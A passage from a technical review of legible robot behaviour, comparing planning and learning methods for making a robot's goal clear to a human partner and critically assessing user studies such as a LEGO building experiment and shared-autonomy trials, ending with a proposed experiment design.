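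An overconfident robot also reacts slowly to contrary evidence. Under the likelihood formula, when yellow bricks are available, someone who expects B is about seven times as likely to lay one as someone who expects A. If the robot divides its belief between A and B, and acts legibly again when its belief in A falls below 0.6, its starting belief determines how soon it responds. From 0.90, one yellow brick lowers the belief to 0.55, and the robot responds. From 0.99, successive yellow bricks lower it to 0.93, 0.64 and 0.20, so the person can lay three wrong bricks before the robot responds. Capping the belief at 0.90 prevents this delay. The inertia coefficient in the 2017 model imposes a similar cap, which is one advantage of the ceilings in the earlier table.

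Designers of shared control limit the robot's influence for a similar reason. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) gives the robot a larger share of control as its confidence rises, but never more than 0.8, so that the user can always correct it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* sets the same limit while the user is steering. Its experiments did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal, and the paper acknowledges that clear, assertive movement could make such an error harder for the user to ignore. But clear movement could also help the user notice the error sooner.

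The bench robot could also be wrong about the job. If a new order for B had reached only the person, every blue brick would be a clear and persuasive mistake. The 2017 model has no way to represent this, because it takes the robot's instruction as certain. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* extends its rule to agents that may be mistaken:

probability of being right × probability that the teammate does not know × cost of a mistake > cost of the message + probability of being wrong × cost of misleading the teammate

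Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the person does not expect A, and that a mistake loses 10 points, a message loses 1 and misleading the person loses 20. If the robot is 90 per cent sure of its instruction, signalling saves an expected 7.2 points and loses an expected 3, so it should signal. At 60 per cent, signalling saves 4.8 and loses 9, so it should not. The person's behaviour is also evidence about the instruction. If they take off a blue brick twice and replace it with a yellow one, they may know something the robot does not, and the robot would do better to stop building and wait for someone to confirm the order.

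## Other ways to compute or learn legible behaviour

The 2017 method makes planning easier by treating the person's mistake as permanent. Other researchers plan with a model of the person's belief that changes, leave the belief out, or pick the clearest of many ordinary plans. These methods differ in what they assume about the person, whether they can correct a wrong initial belief, and how much computation they need.

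### Planning to change a belief

*Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that searches for actions that bring the observer to a desired belief, whereas a planner normally searches for actions that bring the world into a desired state. The belief is clear enough once the observer's probability for the true goal exceeds that for every other goal by at least 1/n, where n is the number of possible goals. The robot doesn't have to make any progress on its task before then, and an ordinary planner can take over afterwards.

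In one example from MacNally and colleagues, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks, but the observer thinks the word could be HABS. Moving the H to the table would be an efficient start for either word, so the robot picks up the S instead and then builds ASH. After that it has no informative moves left, but if the observer still has doubts, it can take the A off and put it back on. MacNally and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which an adult repeatedly bumped into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that they wanted to put something inside. Repetition made more sense in the experiment than in the maze loops described earlier, because the toddler could see what was stopping the adult.

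The planner predicts beliefs with an "observer stereotype", which consists of a likelihood formula and a prior. A designer can therefore model a person who initially expects the wrong goal, although the experiments gave every goal the same prior. The prior matters on the larger plate with three places for blue bricks, for example when the robot alternates blue and far red bricks. For a person with no initial preference, A is ahead by 0.57 after two bricks, so a planner that assumed equal priors would stop there. That would be one brick too early for a person who starts with 0.7 on B, because for them A is ahead by only 0.16 after two bricks and by 0.71 after the third.

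After each action, the planner searches again for the next one. It keeps the search short by discarding any state that contains neither a new fact about the world nor a new probability. Choosing an action took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds on average, depending on the type of problem.

MacNally and colleagues compared their planner with an ordinary one on nine types of problem, using three kinds of simulated observer. Two kinds judged actions by cost, as the planner assumed. With their planner, these observers reached a clear belief after 37 to 85 per cent as many actions as with the ordinary one. The third kind looked for landmarks, the steps that every plan for a goal must include. For this observer, their planner did about as well as the ordinary one on five types of problem and needed 34 to 92 per cent more actions on the other four. A robot that is wrong about how its observer reasons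 can therefore be less clear than one that doesn't try to communicate.

### Observer-aware decision processes

MacNally and colleagues tested transparent planning only on problems in which every action has a certain outcome. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, lifted this restriction with the legible MDP. Its states pair the situation in the world with the observer's belief, and its reward rises as that belief approaches certainty about the true goal. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) generalised it to the observer-aware MDP, in which the reward can favour any belief the designer chooses, including a false one. The value of a policy is

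V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ × R(B(hₜ)) ], summed from t = 0 to the planning horizon H

Here, s is the starting state and hₜ is the history up to time t. The function B turns this history into the observer's belief, and R scores that belief. The factor γ discounts later scores, and E averages over the possible outcomes of the robot's actions.

For legibility, R can be minus the straight-line distance between the observer's probabilities and certainty about the true goal. If the true goal is A, certainty is the point (1, 0, 0). For the person who gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.7 and C 0.1, the near red brick then scores −1.11, the far red brick −1.14 and the blue brick −0.67. If the probabilities of B and C were swapped, the scores of the blue and far red bricks would swap too. A single policy can correct both misconceptions because its choice of brick depends on the person's belief, whereas the 2017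 method needs a separate table for each misconception.

However, the robot has to know what the observer believes. The framework assumes that the observer only watches, sees every state and action, and reasons in a way the robot knows exactly. It also assumes that the robot sees the whole state and that its reward depends on the observer's belief. Miura and Zilberstein prove that under these assumptions their model is equivalent to a far more general one, in which several agents reason about each other. Two of the assumptions don't hold at the bench, because the person lays bricks and the robot doesn't know what they expect. A designer could have the robot plan again after each reply, using its latest estimate as the new prior, but the plan still wouldn't account for what the robot might learn from later replies.

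Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete when the observer uses Bayes' rule and the horizon is limited. The proof again uses a logic puzzle, this time with the observer's belief recording how each variable in a formula is set. Each variable has its own hypothesis about the agent, and setting the variable to false rules out that hypothesis. At the end, the agent earns a reward if the recorded settings make the formula true. This reward has little to do with legibility, so the theorem doesn't show that planning with an ordinary legibility reward is equally hard.

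An exact search, limited to an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, failed to solve two legibility problems, one in a maze and one about a car at a crossing. A search based on random simulations found better policies than the efficient policy in every problem except one, where the efficient policy was already the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) added methods with guarantees, which round the observer's belief to points on a grid. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, three goals give 66 possible beliefs, but ten goals give 92,378. A grid would therefore work well for the bench but poorly for a large catalogue of patterns.

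The clearest policy can also perform arbitrarily badly. In the 2020 paper, a car that accelerates to show that it won't yield may fail to stop when the car ahead slows down. Miura and Zilberstein therefore allow only actions whose long-term value is within a fixed amount of the best action's. The limit applies to each move separately, so a limit of 1 point still lets the robot lose up to 10 points over ten moves.

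### Observers who see only part of the scene

Lepers and colleagues extended the framework to observers with an incomplete view. After each move, the observer receives an observation, which may be empty, and the agent knows what it was. Their maze agent kept returning to the same visible square. Planning remains PSPACE-complete.

The clearest route can change when the observer has an incomplete view. In one maze, the agent took the shorter of two routes when the observer was certain to notice it in any visible square. When the observer noticed it there only half the time, the agent took a longer route with more visible squares. The observer can also learn from not seeing the agent, for example by inferring that it has turned off when it leaves one visible square and doesn't appear in the next.

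The legible agent did moderately better than an efficient one. On a score that combines the observer's uncertainty with a small penalty per move, it lost 13 per cent less in a maze with reliable sightings and 7 per cent less in the maze where sightings depended on chance.

This framework also allows the goal to change during the task, although the legibility experiments kept it fixed. Its weakness is that it assumes the agent knows what the observer has seen. A robot usually can't be sure whether a person was watching at a given moment or looking at their phone.

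### Scoring each action on its own

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, avoid planning over beliefs by giving each action in each state a fixed legibility score. Their policy-legible MDP uses the formula

legibility = exp(β × Q of the action under the true goal) / Σ exp(β × Q of the action under each goal)

Q is the action's long-term value for a robot that pursues that goal efficiently. The sum covers all the goals, including the true one. Because the scores never change, the robot faces an ordinary MDP, and the time needed to solve it grows moderately with the number of states. Using long-term values also gives credit to preparatory moves, which the observer in the 2017 model undervalues.

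Faria and colleagues tested the policy-legible MDP against the legible MDP in mazes with up to 5,625 squares and up to ten goals, allowing two hours per problem. The policy-legible MDP solved every problem. The legible MDP failed on 40 to 60 per cent of them in most tests, and on 4 to 13 per cent in mazes of 100 squares or fewer. When the number of goals varied, neither method's behaviour was significantly clearer. But Faria and colleagues left out failed and slow runs to compare equal numbers of results, so the comparison of clarity over-represents problems that were easy enough for the legible MDP.

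This approach is fast because it ignores both what the person expected at the start and what they have seen since. Without the person's expectation, the blue and far red bricks get the same score, even for a person who firmly expects B. Adding the expectation as a prior would break the tie, but the robot would then need a different set of scores for each expectation, and so would again need one policy per misconception.

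The formula also ignores how good the other available bricks would have been for each pattern. It compares only the chosen brick's value across the three patterns. If immediate rewards are used in place of long-term values, the near red brick therefore scores exactly one third, whereas the earlier observer model counted it slightly against A.

Another test, by Faria and colleagues, suggests that this kind of score is most useful when the examples of behaviour come from unconnected situations. A learning program had to identify the goal from such examples. It was right about 80 per cent of the time after five legible examples, but needed seven efficient ones to do as well. When the examples formed a continuous route, the difference was not significant, because a program given a whole route can often work out the goal from efficient behaviour alone. People also did better with the legible policy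 in an online study, although they had no reason to expect a particular goal beforehand.

### Clear leaders in teams

A legible action can take the robot longer and still save the team time. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* tested this with pairs of simulated agents. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to complete its targets, and a follower had to infer the next target from the leader's movements. The leader used either an efficient policy or a policy-legible one, and the follower always acted efficiently on its best guess.

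In the first task, the two agents had to collect six food items, and both had to stand next to an item to pick it up. Pairs with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes and did about equally well on the other two. Their followers recognised each target half a step to one step sooner on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares and 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger grids, probably because the leader had more room there to choose a distinctive route.

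The second task was to catch seven prey that ran away. On a 10 by 10 grid, pairs with a legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for pairs with an efficient leader. On the two larger grids, the difference was not significant. The paper suggests that a leader who goes straight for the prey gives them less time to gather in groups, which offsets the benefit of legibility. The bench is more like the first task, because bricks don't move away. But every follower in these tests was a program that used Bayesian inference, and none had to give up a firm belief in the wrong target.

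Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to make their goals clear while they learn the task. Each agent receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for bringing its teammates' belief about its goal closer to the true goal. In their introductory example, a leader takes a longer route to an exit, but the follower recognises the exit sooner, so the pair needs 16 moves instead of 18.

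This bonus rewards a change in clarity, so it avoids much of the trouble with hovering and loops. Suppose the difference is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to A. The blue brick, which raises A from 0.20 to 0.46, then earns 0.82. Nearby red bricks lose points if they lower the probability again. The robot's total bonus can't exceed 1.61, the difference at the start, however long it continues.

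Liu and colleagues show that an agent gains nothing from a loop if its teammates have the same belief whenever it returns to the same state. An observer who remembers earlier moves doesn't meet this condition, so a short detour to repeat a signal could still help. Their training resets every belief to equal probabilities at the start of an episode. To prepare for a person who expects B, a designer would have to start some episodes with a belief that favours B.

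### Picking the clearest of many ordinary plans

A designer who already has a planner may not need a new one. Persiani and Hellström did this work in 2021, although the paper went online in 2026. They use the following procedure.

1. Ask an ordinary planner for a plan that reaches the true goal. Then forbid that plan and ask for another, until there are k plans.
2. Translate each plan into the observer's version of the task.
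3. After each step of each plan, calculate how probable the observer would find every goal.
4. Carry out the plan with the highest average legibility, less the length penalty described earlier.

The observer model includes a prior, so the procedure can allow for a person who initially expects the wrong goal. However, the procedure has to start again to respond to the person's moves, which would be a problem on the bench because each of those moves changes the plate.

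Persiani and Hellström tested the procedure on nine standard types of planning problem, with four possible goals in each. With 200 plans and no length penalty, the average legibility score was 1.54 times that of the efficient plan, and the average length was 2.09 times that of the efficient plan. Individual results varied widely. The table gives some of the results for an observer who sees every detail of the actions, again with 200 plans and no penalty.

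| Type of problem | Legibility relative to the efficient plan | Length relative to the efficient plan |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Grid navigation | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A moderately longer plan was much clearer in the kitchen, but in grid navigation a plan that was a third longer was hardly clearer. Blocks world accounts for much of the average increase in length. Without it, the average for the observer in the table falls from 2.00 to 1.47 times the efficient length.

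A length penalty of 0.01 per step reduced the overall averages to 1.16 for legibility and 1.36 for length. With a penalty of 0.1, the chosen plans were almost the same as the efficient ones. A designer therefore has to tune the penalty for each type of task. The legibility figures are ratios of a computed score, so a value of 1.54 doesn't mean that 54 per cent more people would recognise the goal.

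The procedure can choose only from the plans it receives. On the bench, the last six bricks of A can be placed in 720 orders, so a planner could return 200 plans that all begin with the same three red bricks. Raising the number of plans from 50 to 200 increased the average legibility score from 1.31 to 1.54 times the efficient plan's, which suggests that the smaller sets often missed clearer plans. Scoring is also slow because, for 200 plans of 15 steps and four goals, step 3 can require solving 12,000 more planning problems, though plans that begin with the same steps can share some results.

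### Learning from existing policies, people and recordings

If a robot has already learned an efficient policy for each goal, it can become more legible without further training. Persiani, in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, adjusts the value of each action when the robot is about to choose:

adjusted value = Q of the action under the true goal + α × log P(true goal | state, action)

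The weight α sets how much clarity counts, and the robot is most likely to choose the action with the highest adjusted value. In a test on a 7 by 7 grid with goals in three corners, the robot under the original policies moved to a wall next to the goal and followed the wall. Under the adjusted policies, it chose a wall that did not also lead to another goal. The test was a small proof of concept without human observers.

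The method assumes that the observer initially considers all goals equally likely, which makes it too cautious on the bench. Using immediate rewards again, the robot would prefer the blue brick to the near red one only if α were above 2.7. If the formula used the person's real expectation of 0.7 for B, an α just above 1.0 would be enough. A designer who knows what mistake people usually make could easily add it as a prior.

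All the methods described so far rely on a model of the observer. A robot can instead learn by trial and error with real people. Faria and colleagues describe work by Busch and colleagues in which a robot practised a task with a person, learned to make its movements more legible, and applied what it learned to other tasks. Such a robot could discover signals that no designer had thought of. It would also adapt to people who start out expecting the wrong goal, if it had practised with some of them.

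Learning from people, like Q-learning, requires many trials. At ten seconds a round, trying each of the 13,500 entries in one of the bench tables once would take 37.5 hours. Also, once a person has learned that today's job is A, they are no longer useful for training on that mistake. Learning from people is therefore more practical for adjusting a few numbers, such as the rationality parameter or the weight on clarity, than for learning a whole policy.

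Legible movement could also come from a diffusion model, which learns from recorded movements to turn random noise into a realistic movement through a series of small corrections. If the model also takes the goal as an input, a designer can push each correction towards movements for the true goal and away from movements for rival goals. A single number sets the strength of the push, so the designer could make the robot's movements more or less clear without retraining the model. This method would suit the arm's reach towards a brick better than the choice of brick. The designer would still have to decide which rival goal the person has in mind.

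### Matching the method to the situation

The table below suggests where each method fits best. "Wrong start" means that the person begins with a misconception.

| Situation | Method | Can it handle a wrong start? | Main computing or training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes one of a few known mistakes and reveals it through their own moves | One policy per misconception, as in the 2017 method | Yes, by estimating the mistake from the person's replies | One table per misconception, learned in advance |
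| Actions have certain outcomes, and the robot can signal before it starts work | Transparent planning (MacNally and colleagues) | Yes, if the designer sets the prior | Less than a second per action in tests |
| The person only watches, and actions may fail | Observer-aware MDP (Miura and Zilberstein) | Yes, if the robot knows the starting belief | A search over beliefs, which is slow for large tasks |
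| The person sees the robot only some of the time | Observer-aware MDP with partial views (Lepers and colleagues) | Yes, if the robot knows the starting belief | A search over beliefs about the whole scene |
| The task has many states, and the person has no strong expectation | Policy-legible MDP (Faria and colleagues) | No | One ordinary MDP per goal, then one for the legible policy |
| A planner already exists, and the robot can fix its plan in advance | Choosing among many plans (Persiani and Hellström) | Yes, if the designer sets the prior | Thousands of planning problems |
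| The robot already has a policy for every goal | Policy regularisation (Persiani) | Only with an added prior | Very little |
| Several artificial agents train together | A bonus for becoming clearer (Liu and colleagues) | Only if training includes wrong starting beliefs | Many simulated episodes |
| Nobody can write a good observer model, but many people can take part | Trial and error with people | Only if some trainees start out wrong | Many hours of people's time |

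## Testing legible policies with people

A policy can score well under the robot's own observer model and still confuse people. Wallkotter and colleagues found only moderate agreement between published legibility scores and people's guesses, so a designer has to test a legible policy with people. On the bench, the main measure is how soon the person comes to expect A and keeps expecting it. Errors, steps, effort and ratings show how this affects the work.

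### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| When the person's belief settles on the true goal | Whether the robot corrects a misconception sooner | Whether the earlier correction helped the work |
| Wrong bricks | What a misconception costs | A misconception in someone who is still laying red bricks |
| Steps to finish | The benefit to the pair as a whole | Whether the benefit came from understanding or from a lucky guess |
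| Effort, such as distance moved or force on a joystick | How much work the robot saves the person or adds | Whether the person did less because they understood |
| Ratings | Whether people like working with the robot | What they believed about the goal |

Researchers measure what people believe in several ways. Zhu and colleagues asked people to give probabilities on sliders after every robot move. Faria and colleagues let people stop a video as soon as they felt sure of the goal, but a cautious viewer may understand early and still wait. Wallkotter and colleagues stopped the movement at fixed points and asked everyone to guess, so everyone who watched the same movement judged the same evidence.

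Tests of legible policies should measure people's behaviour as well as collect their ratings. In the hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people's changes of speed differed significantly between controllers, but their ratings of clarity did not.

Most papers on legible movement compare a path from their own method with one alternative path to the same goal. The result holds only for that movement, and comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments. Wallkotter and colleagues avoided this by collecting people's guesses only once, for a fixed set of movements. A designer could do the same for the bench with recorded sequences of bricks. This would be an easy way to reject a bad observer model, but it couldn't replace a test with a working partner, whose replies change what the robot does next.

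### The LEGO experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested their method with ten people, with an average age of 26. Their robotics experience averaged 2.3 on a three-point scale from none to professional, so they were not typical of factory workers. Each person took turns with a robot to build LEGO patterns, and the robot always went first. The person knew the three possible patterns but not which one was the goal.

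Each person completed 18 runs in no particular order. The runs were split evenly between two sets of three patterns (nine each) and also among three robot modes (six each).

- In the efficient mode, the robot always placed the closest component.
- In the legible mode, it used the full method, including its own estimate of what the person expected.
- In the third mode, it acted legibly but replaced its estimate with the belief that the person had stated on the sliders.

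Zhu and colleagues asked each pair to finish the pattern with as little travel as possible. They thought the modes would barely differ if the only aim was to finish.

After each run, participants rated four statements on a five-point scale. They rated both legible modes more favourably than the efficient one on all four. The table gives the p-values, the probabilities of differences at least this large if the mode had no effect on the ratings. For comparisons between two modes, Zhu and colleagues counted p-values below 0.017 as significant.

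| Statement about the robot | All three modes | Efficient and legible | Efficient and legible with stated belief | The two legible modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It acted efficiently | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 | 0.8591 |
| It adapted when I was in doubt | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.2789 |
| It reacted when I made errors | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.5525 |
| Its choice of actions was helpful | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.8552 |

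People rated the robot as more efficient in the legible mode than in the efficient mode, even though it always took the closest brick in the efficient mode. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some participants judged efficiency by the number of steps, which was higher on average in the efficient mode.

The objective results also favored the legible modes. With either one, participants on average held the right expectation for a larger share of the run, made fewer errors per step and finished in fewer steps. The number of steps also varied less. In the efficient mode, a participant who guessed the goal correctly at the start could finish very quickly, while one who guessed wrong took much longer.

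### How much the LEGO results can support

The p-values overstate the evidence. If the modes made no difference, the probability that all ten people would favour the same mode would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. A test that uses one value per person can't give a smaller p-value than this, but all eight comparisons with the efficient mode do. The tests must therefore have counted several answers from each person as if they were independent. The preference could still be real, since if all ten people agreed, the p-value of 0.002 would be well below the 0.017 limit.

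Ten people are also too few to detect a subtle difference. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) calculates the sample needed for a Friedman test, which Zhu and colleagues used to compare all three modes. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting weak agreement among participants (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the test needs 37 people with four conditions and 30 with five. The same formula gives 49 for three conditions. With ten people, the agreement would have to be nearly five times as strong for the same chance of detecting it. Small samples are common in this field, and the paper cites a median of 20 people for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

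The sample size needed also depends on the measure. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimates that a sample of 25 participants would support one of the paper's hypotheses only 41 per cent of the time. The chance of detecting a difference in perceived efficiency in the harder task was 90 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues report only means and standard deviations for the objective measures, with no significance tests. Their measure of settled belief is a share of the run, so it favours longer runs. If two people settle on the right goal after eight steps, and one finishes in 12 steps and the other in 20, their scores are 33 and 60 per cent. In this experiment the bias worked against the legible modes, which had shorter runs on average and still scored higher.

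The error analysis leaves out runs in which the participant guessed the goal correctly and made no errors. This is understandable, since a person with no misconception can't show whether the robot corrects one. But the sliders appeared only after the robot had moved, so a correct first answer could be a lucky guess or the result of a good hint from the robot's move.

Suppose each mode had 30 runs, with no errors in 10 of the efficient runs and 20 of the legible ones, and an error rate of 20 per cent in each of the others. The average error rate over all runs would be 13 per cent for the efficient mode and 7 per cent for the legible one. Without the error-free runs, both averages would be 20 per cent. Excluding error-free runs may therefore have hidden part of the benefit.

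### What the sliders may have changed

Asking people what they believe can change what they do. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* uses the term "reactivity" for changes in behaviour or performance caused by measurement. On the bench, a slider that lists A, B and C reminds the person after every robot move that the job may not be B.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested this in a repeated two-player game. Each player chose one of two options, and one player won if the choices matched while the other won if they didn't. Forty pairs played 36 rounds without being asked any questions, 46 pairs guessed their partner's next choice, and another 46 gave probabilities for it and earned money for accuracy.

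The questions changed play only for the player who could win 19 times as much from one matching pair as from the other. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the large prize attracted these players almost automatically, and that the questions made them think harder about their partner. Some other experiments found no such effect. If Rutström and Wilcox's explanation is right, the sliders would matter most for someone building B out of habit, because deliberate thought would lead that person to choose a different brick than habit would.

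All three LEGO modes used the sliders, so the slider questions alone can't explain why the legible modes did better. The questions could have increased the difference by drawing attention to hints, or reduced it by making people more careful with the efficient robot. Practice may also have had an effect, since participants could have learned after several runs that an unusually long reach was a hint.

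### Why similar ratings don't validate the belief estimate

To show that the two legible modes are equivalent, Zhu and colleagues would have to choose the largest difference in ratings that wouldn't matter, perhaps half a point on the five-point scale, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

Even truly equal ratings would be weak evidence about the estimate, because the robot uses its belief only to decide whether to act legibly and which misconception to correct. If B is the leading wrong goal and A is below the switching threshold, the robot will follow the same policy whether it gives B a probability of 0.42 or 0.90. The estimate could therefore be far off without changing anything participants see.

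The sliders are also an imperfect standard. Rutström and Wilcox found that, in their game, beliefs inferred from past moves could predict a player's next action better than the player's stated beliefs. A more direct check of the LEGO robot would compare its estimate with both the slider answer and the person's next brick in each round. Zhu and colleagues collected the data for this comparison but report only the ratings and each mode's overall performance.

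### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

In the *Legible Shared Autonomy* experiments, the user knows the goal, and the robot has to show through its movement which goal it has inferred. If its guess is clear and correct, the user can let go of the joystick and let the robot finish.

In the simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Each person completed 15 trials, five at each of three weights on legibility. Halfway through each trial, the dot stopped and the person said whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. After the 15 trials, they did one more at each weight and rated it out of 10.

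| Weight on legibility | Named the robot's guess correctly | Said it had understood | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 38% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Guessing between two targets would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the efficient movement revealed almost nothing about which target the robot was heading for. A weight of 5 solved most of this problem. Doubling the weight to 10 made the movement seem more intuitive but did not improve collaboration, and some people found the robot too assertive at that weight.

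The improvement from 54 to 96 per cent is large, but people may not have got every answer from the movement alone. They knew their own target, so they could answer correctly by naming it whenever the robot had guessed right. The researchers did not directly test whether people could recognise a mistake when the robot was confidently wrong.

They then had 15 people use a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart, in five trials with efficient movement and five with legible movement. Legible movement reduced the average joystick input by 27 per cent and increased the duration by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The test statistic for duration implies that no participant was faster on average with legible movement. Total joystick input fell by less, roughly 18 per cent, because the 27 per cent figure is an average over time and the legible trials lasted longer.

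The drop in effort suggests that people recognised the robot's guess and stopped steering. The robot took more control once its confidence passed 0.6, but it did so in both conditions, so this rule alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers did not pause the real arm to ask what people understood, because stopping it partway could have been unsafe. The evidence that users could identify the robot's guess therefore comes from the simulation.

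Ratings of the real arm also rose, from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.93. The paper concludes that good collaboration depends mainly on understanding the robot, but people who liked one version may have given it high marks on both questions.

### Guessing a robot's destination in a maze

Faria and colleagues tested their policy-legible MDP with 150 people online. About 88 per cent had little or no experience with robots, so the group was closer to the general public than the LEGO participants were. Each person watched ten videos of a robot heading for one of six coloured areas in a maze. Some saw only legible routes and the others only efficient ones. They knew beforehand that they should answer as quickly as possible. They stopped each video when they thought they knew the destination, named it and rated their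 confidence.

| Result | Efficient policy | Legible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | About 70% | About 85% |
| Average time | 18.22 s | 15.67 s |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.78 | 6.08 |

The difference in accuracy is convincing. The chi-square statistic of 48.9 is about what a test on all 1,500 answers would give, although each person gave ten related answers. Even if each person's ten answers were only as informative as one, the statistic would be about 4.9, still above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

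The difference in time is harder to interpret, because Faria and colleagues counted a wrong guess as taking the full length of the video. The legible policy would have a better average time even if people who answered correctly were no faster. Accuracy alone would explain the whole 2.55-second gap if people who answered correctly typically stopped the video about 17 seconds before it ended. Separate times for correct and wrong guesses would show whether people also reached correct answers faster with the legible policy.

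### Correcting a robot that may be making a mistake

Clear movement could also help people notice a robot's mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in holes, and they could push the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. They knew that each shape belonged in the hole of the same colour, but they had to infer where the arm was going.

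Each person supervised 64 trials with one of six robots. Each robot's plans were set to succeed in either 25 or 75 per cent of trials, and its movement was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading at first. Half of the failing plans ended in a hole of the wrong colour and half missed the holes. Wang and colleagues told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful trials would earn them more money. In fact, its plans were fixed and everyone received the full payment.

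| Result | Robot planned to succeed 25% of the time | Robot planned to succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Time until correction, legible movement | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Time until correction, predictable movement | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People corrected the more reliable robot sooner, missed fewer of its failures and interrupted more of its successes. Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they thought people would trust a reliable robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people expected more of it and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, while giving the unreliable robot the benefit of the doubt.

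Legible movement had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, and the study found no evidence that it led to earlier corrections. One likely reason is that people acted late. With legible movement, they waited on average until the arm had covered 84 per cent of its path for the reliable robot and 96 per cent for the unreliable one. By then, even an efficient path shows where the arm is going. Also, many of the failures were near misses beside the correct hole. Legible movement may not reveal these, because it is designed to help an observer tell one hole from another.

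Greater physical effort correlated with more precise corrections, but only very weakly (between 0.01 and 0.18). For the unreliable robot, the correlation was lower with legible than with predictable movement (p = 0.0075). This difference would not be significant if the study's correction for multiple tests covered all 11 comparisons the paper lists.

With only ten people per robot, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of legibility. The timing analysis also treats repeated corrections by the same person as independent. The error-rate analysis avoids this problem because it uses one value per person.

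On the bench, taking off the blue brick is the equivalent of an unnecessary correction. The supervisors in this study knew the right answer but misjudged the robot's movement, whereas a person who expects B may see exactly what the robot has done and be wrong about the job. Still, the results suggest that the robot's past reliability affects how quickly people overrule it, so a test of legible bricks should keep it constant across conditions.

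### A test that starts with a wrong expectation

None of these four studies deliberately gave people a wrong expectation about the goal of the task. The LEGO participants did not know the goal, so any misconception came from their own guess. In the shared-control and correction studies, people knew the right target, and the maze viewers had no reason to favour one destination. The correction study came closest because some movements misled people about where the arm was going, but they still knew where the shape belonged.

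This omission matters because expecting a particular goal, like expecting efficiency, can even change where people think a hand was. In *One Step Ahead*, Hudson, Nicholson and colleagues (2015) showed people a reaching or withdrawing hand and asked whether a marker matched its final position. People more often accepted a wrong marker if it was displaced in the direction they had expected the hand to move.

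Experimenters can create such expectations through practice. *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding before and beyond the Unfolding of Movement* describes studies in which participants watched someone pick up food either to eat it or to offer it. One intention was more likely than the other, depending on the colour of the plate. When later videos stopped before the movement was clear, participants leaned towards the intention they had learned to associate with the plate's colour.

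A similar procedure would work for the bench.

1. Have most participants build B with the robot until they can do so from memory. Have a comparison group practise A, B and C equally often. Keep the robot equally reliable for everyone.
2. Before the robot's first move in the real test, ask a randomly chosen fifth of the participants which pattern they expect. This checks that the practice worked without putting everyone on their guard.
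3. Change the job to A for a random half of those who practised B, and tell only the robot. The job stays B for the other half, who show what unnecessary hints cost a person who is already right.
4. Assign each person one of three robots at random. One is efficient, and another uses the full legible method. The third acts legibly in the same rounds, and against the same misconceptions, as it did with an earlier participant. If the third robot does as well as the second, estimating this person's belief has added nothing.
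5. Use only the first changed job from each person, because they will be suspicious afterwards. This requires a larger sample. If 60 per cent of people lay a yellow brick with the efficient robot and 30 per cent do so with the legible one, the experiment needs about 42 people in each of these groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
6. Make the number of wrong bricks the main measure, since counting them requires no questions. To measure belief, pause once at a randomly chosen round and ask what the person thinks the pattern is, first in their own words and then on sliders. Leave some participants unquestioned until the end, to see whether the pause changes how people build.
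7. Before collecting data, decide how to analyse them and how small a difference would count as no difference. Use one value per person and keep every run, including those with a correct first guess. Afterwards, tell participants about the hidden change of job, as Wang and colleagues did with their deception.
8. Run a separate test in which the person knows the right job and the robot has the wrong one. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) offers a model for this. People told a robot which object to put on which plate and said "stop" if they noticed an error. The robot sometimes picked up the wrong object, which was an early error, and sometimes chose the wrong plate, which was a late one. The key events came at the same moments in every trial. On the bench, the experimenter would record how soon people stop the efficient and legible robots, and how many people let a confident robot finish the wrong pattern.
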